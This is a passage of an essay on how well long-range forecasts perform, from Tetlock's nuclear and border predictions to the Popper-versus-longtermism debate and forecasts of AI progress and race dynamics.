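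The forecasters had estimated the chance that each of 21 countries or groups would openly become a nuclear power within five, ten and twenty-five years. In 1997 they had also judged 40 possible border changes and secessions. Tetlock and colleagues wanted to avoid hopeless questions, such as who would be the American president in twenty-five years, and trivial ones, such as whether Pakistan was more likely than Iceland to build a bomb.

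The table shows the average Brier penalty over the three horizons. The second column gives the penalty for someone who assigned every question the same probability, equal to the true overall frequency of the events, which nobody could have known in advance. It is calculated from the event frequencies that Tetlock and colleagues report.

| Subject | Same probability every time | Specialists | Other forecasters |
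| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New nuclear powers | about 0.08 | 0.034 | 0.057 |
| Borders and secessions | about 0.13 | 0.097 | 0.092 |

Both groups beat this rule on both nuclear weapons and borders, but specialists had an advantage only on nuclear weapons. As forecasts looked further ahead, errors grew two and a half times as fast for borders as for nuclear weapons. One likely reason is that a country needs years to build a bomb and usually leaves signs of the work, whereas a border can move after a sudden war or the collapse of a government.

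This is some, though not strong, evidence of skill at forecasting twenty-five years ahead. Only 13 people took part in 1988, four of them specialists, and 34 in 1997, 11 of them nuclear specialists. Only three countries (India, Pakistan and North Korea) changed their nuclear status during the period. Tetlock and colleagues also checked how the scores would have changed if history had gone differently. The specialists' lead would have been larger if Iran had built a bomb by 2022, and would have disappeared if there had been a nuclear war.

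Long horizons also call for arithmetic that people often get wrong. If an event has the same chance f of happening each year, and one year doesn't affect the next, the chance that it happens at least once in T years is

1 − (1 − f)^T.

A 1% yearly chance of nuclear war therefore becomes 63.4% over a century, not the 100% you would get by adding the yearly chances or the 1% you would get by averaging them. But the formula is right only if the yearly chance stays the same, which is Popper's condition that the system must be stationary, and that is a bold assumption over a century of changing weapons and alliances.

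Population is easier to forecast. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* quotes a forecast from 1980 that the world's population would rise from 4.1 billion in 1975 to 6.35 billion in 2000. That was roughly 3% above the real figure of about 6.15 billion, while a forecast of no change would have been a third too low. Most people who would be alive in 2000 had already been born, and birth rates seldom change quickly across the whole world. Few old forecasts are so easy to score, and Open Philanthropy found that many were too vague to judge and that the data for others may no longer exist.

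The philosopher Daniel Little tried to set out which kinds of social forecasts are defensible. In *Predictions*, a post from around the start of 2009, he accepted short extensions of stable trends, and probabilities for a limited range of outcomes when the causes are known. He rejected the idea of calculating a society's whole future state from its present state and a set of laws. His examples of reasonable forecasts included that unemployment in Michigan would pass 10% within six months and that Governor Rod Blagojevich of Illinois would leave office in the same period. Both happened. He also expected Germany to lead the world in solar energy research by 2020, but by then China was publishing far more of it than Germany.

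### Are climate and AI forecasts different in kind?

Longtermists care about periods far longer than twenty-five years. In 2021 this led to a dispute over whether Popper had refuted them. Masrani argued in *Why longtermism isn't an idea that could save one hundred billion* that he had, and Max Daniel, who worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, disputed this.

Daniel's main example was climate change. The effects of warming by 2100 will depend on batteries, carbon removal and other technology that nobody can fully foresee. By Popper's standard this makes the outcome unpredictable, yet few people conclude that governments should do nothing. Most compare the likely results of different policies. Daniel saw no reason why longtermists couldn't do the same for AI. Predicting when dangerous AI will arrive may be harder than predicting the climate, but in his view the two problems differ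 "in degree, not in kind". He also thought people have to estimate the probability of uncertain dangers, since a good forecast of the temperature in 2100 is of little use if AI kills everyone in 2050.

Masrani answered that climate forecasts rest on laws and AI forecasts on trends. Carbon dioxide absorbs heat wherever it is, and warmer air can hold more water vapour, which warms the planet further. These relations will still hold in 2100. Each AI system has been better than the last, but that is only a trend and may stop.

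Masrani is right about the physics. But to forecast the temperature in 2100, climate scientists also need to know how much carbon people will emit. They can't derive that from any law, so they publish a range of scenarios. Even the physical part is less secure than Masrani's contrast suggests. He himself cites a 2008 survey in which only 19% of climate scientists thought their models did a good job of projecting sea levels fifty years ahead.

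AI researchers have found that a language model's errors in predicting text fall in a regular way as they use more data and computing power. This is a better basis for forecasts than extrapolating from past dates because, like a law, it relates a condition to a result. But they have checked it only over a limited range, and they can't use it to predict which abilities a given improvement will bring. So Daniel is right that AI and climate forecasts both combine regularities with guesses about what people will do, though the regularities behind climate forecasts are much better understood, as Masrani says. A decision maker can use probabilities for both but should trust them to different extents.

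Probabilities cause more trouble when longtermists multiply them by the number of future lives. In a revised version of *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill listed six scenarios for that number. They range from 10¹⁴, if people stay on Earth about as long as a typical mammal species lasts, to 10⁴⁵, if digital minds spread through the Milky Way. Masrani says all six make the mistake of extending a trend without limit.

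That is a little unfair, because a scenario doesn't say that something will happen. The arithmetic is a bigger problem, because someone who gives the largest scenario one chance in a billion still has to count it as 10³⁶ expected lives, 10²² times as many as there are in the smallest. The number with the least evidence behind it therefore determines the result, and nobody can check whether one in a billion was right.

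The case for preventing human extinction doesn't depend on such figures. A government that deflects an asteroid needs to forecast only the asteroid's path. It doesn't need a law of history to know that extinction would leave no later generations. It is harder to know whether an AI policy makes extinction less likely, because that depends on how companies, governments and the technology respond over several decades. Forecasters have little record of success with such questions.

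Masrani also compares longtermists to the Marxists of Popper's youth, who believed they had a duty to help bring about what was coming anyway. The comparison fits people who think superintelligent AI is certain to arrive and solve humanity's problems, but it is a poor fit for those who fear extinction, because they believe the future could go either way. Popper also warned that nobody may treat the misery of one generation as "a mere means" to the lasting happiness of later ones, and that warning applies to both groups.

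Anders Sandberg (2021), in *Popper vs macrohistory*, a talk to the Oxford Karl Popper Society, asked where Popper's critique "overshoots its goal" and in what sense people can study the distant future with falsifiable claims. Physical limits provide some of these claims. If nothing travels faster than light, no spacecraft that leaves Earth in 2026 will reach a star a thousand light years away before 3026, whatever engines people invent. An earlier arrival would refute the forecast, and only a discovery that overturned relativity could make one possible. So using Popper's argument against every forecast a thousand years ahead takes it too far. But historicists wanted to know things like whether anybody will make the journey, which this forecast doesn't cover.

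### What AI progress since 2021 shows

Masrani gave "we will have AGI in the next 50 years" as an example of a completely nonsensical prediction. AGI (artificial general intelligence) is roughly AI that can match people across a wide range of tasks. In July 2025 AI systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each earned gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, by solving five of the six problems. By late 2026 AI systems had solved open problems in mathematics and could often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Two researchers have given dates well within Masrani's fifty years. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, has long put the chance of AGI by 2028 at about 50%. Ege Erdil, who is more cautious, gave 2040 as his middle estimate for full automation in a debate published by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel.

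So Masrani was wrong to call the forecast nonsensical. People could give reasons for it in 2021, and the evidence since then has moved strongly in its favour. But a few years of rapid progress don't turn a trend into a law. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), by the AI evaluator METR, measured tasks by how long they take a skilled person. It found that the length of tasks the best AI systems could complete with about 50% success had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019, and faster in 2024. So even this trend changed pace, speeding up although sceptics had expected it to slow.

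When a trend speeds up or slows down, the dates forecasters derive from it change too. Suppose in 2026 a forecaster moves her date for superhuman AI from 2031 to 2028. That is a large change for an event she had expected in five years, and it suggests her earlier probabilities were poorly founded. We also can't use five years of progress to test what longtermists say about the next million years.

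Forecasts of AI have a long history of errors, both by people who expect growth to accelerate and by people who expect it to level off. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) describes how the American historian Henry Adams extended the growth of coal production into a "Law of Acceleration". In 1909 he predicted that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. In 2005 Theodore Modis, a critic of such claims, fitted an S-shaped curve to the spread of the internet. Such a curve assumes that growth slows and then stops, but the forecaster still has to guess when. Modis expected use to level off at about 72%, but in the United States it has since reached about 92%.

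Fisher and Severini distinguish people who think AI will certainly transform society from those who think it probably will. They argue that both groups' dispute with sceptics depends largely on views about history and technology that science can't prove. That is less true now that people can test whether AI does a given task as well as an expert. Their other point has held up better. They think belief in AGI pressures companies and governments to build it first, and that if AGI does become inevitable, it will be largely because enough powerful competitors believed it was.

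Suppose two companies would both prefer to develop AI slowly, but each would rather race than let the other win. Both will race if each expects the other to, but both may hold back if each trusts the other to do the same. A forecast that they will race would come true if both companies believed it, and so would a forecast that they will wait. The same is true of a rumour that a bank is failing and a report that it is safe.

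Fisher and Severini don't measure how much of the investment in AI comes from such beliefs, and companies also build AI because customers pay for it. Belief can't produce a physically impossible machine, but it can affect how soon and how carefully people build a possible one. If AGI arrives after such a race, that won't show it was inevitable, just as the failure of Merton's bank didn't show that the rumour was true when it began.
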